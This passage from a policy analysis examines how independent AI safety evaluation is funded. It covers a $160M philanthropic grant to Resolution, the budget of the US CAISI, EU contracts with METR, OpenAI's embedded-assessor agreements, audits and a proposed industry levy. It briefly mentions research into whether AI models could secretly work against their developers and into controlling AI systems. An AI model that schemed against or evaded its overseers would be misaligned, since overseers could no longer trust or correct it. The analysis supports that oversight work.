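Governments also have to compete with philanthropy for staff. Berger told Smith that nonprofits can train people whom regulators might later hire, but Resolution drew people out of government. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, founded it in June 2026 with two members of the institute's Alignment Team and researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI models learn. More of the Alignment Team were to follow. Resolution announced Coefficient Giving's grant within weeks, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M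 Commitment* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is worth about two years of the UK institute's whole budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it does not match the shares that frontier AI companies offer. Few government departments could respond to an offer like that, especially in six weeks.

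Coefficient Giving funded these researchers' move out of government, but they had their own reasons for wanting a large independent organization, such as bringing different lines of theory together and automating much of the research. They also chose not to join an AI company, partly because "we might need to yell" if they found that alignment was very hard. They work on alignment rather than testing companies' models, so the UK institute's evaluation work may have lost less than the size of the grant suggests. But the institute did lose its chief scientist, and Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. In the runway formula, c is therefore 1 for Resolution, and if Coefficient Giving left, Resolution would have to cover its full budget from reserves.

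The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is much smaller. Congress allocated it $10 million, according to a letter from House members requesting full funding for the government's AI testing work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. Congress was still working on the budget in June 2026. Even $28 million is less than Coefficient Giving has recommended for Redwood in a year.

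CAISI would use the increase partly to test commercial AI systems for hacking, chemical and biological threats, which is oversight work. But the request also commits it to promoting American AI abroad and to analyzing Chinese models. An agency with those duties may be reluctant to publish a damaging report about an American company. The same request would also shrink CAISI's parent organization, NIST, by cutting funding for its laboratories from $844 million to $729 million.

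The European AI Office's contract with METR covers methods for judging whether people could lose control of an AI system. Such contracts pay for particular tasks a regulator needs, so they cannot easily replace general support. One advantage they have over donations is that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it from the company. This would weaken the company's control over who examines its model.

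### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, pledged in a White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports. In October it was still unclear how these evaluators should be funded, what access they would have and whom they would report to, according to CNBC.

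Donors seem to pay for some of the evaluators working at Anthropic. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so its donations and other income presumably cover the salaries of its six employees there. At a high estimate of $1 million a year each, including overheads, they would cost $6 million a year. Anthropic pays for the evaluators from Faculty, which is part of Accenture. If METR's donors left, Anthropic could still have evaluators in its offices, but it would be paying for them.

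OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described the company's approach a year earlier. Outside assessors received either money or cheaper computing power, and payment did not depend on favorable results, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. Under those terms, OpenAI cannot withhold payment because a result is unfavorable, but it can still choose a friendlier assessor next time.

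On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
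| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen good assessors, but he noted none of them would check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

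OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but these agreements clearly offer less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. One useful protection in its agreement with Apollo is that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding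 is unfavorable.

OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so a company could presumably end such a program when the contracts ran out. An evaluator that replaced a lost donor's money with payments for this work would depend on one company for access and part of its income.

### Audit fees

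A law can make companies pay for audits whether or not they like the results. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Mandatory audits would create steady demand, but METR would have to change its policy against taking audit fees from companies or leave the work to consultancies and for-profit firms.

Much of the work Coefficient Giving supports would not count as auditing. A company that needs a safety certificate has no reason to pay for Epoch's estimates of data center growth or most of Redwood's research on controlling AI systems, because neither certifies a company's safety. If Coefficient Giving left, audit fees might keep some testing going, but public data and new methods might disappear.

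A pooled levy would solve more of the problem. Replacing the $58 million a year that Coefficient Giving has recommended for Redwood and Epoch would cost the six companies in the White House accord less than $10 million each per year. If an independent board distributed the money, no company could punish an evaluator by refusing to renew its contract. The companies would still lobby over the size of the levy and who sits on the board, and they would still control access unless the law also required them to provide it.

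Timing is a problem for all of these plans. A nonprofit that lost 96% of its income in December 2026, with a year's reserves and no new donors, would run out of money around the end of 2027, when the audits under the Illinois law would only be starting.
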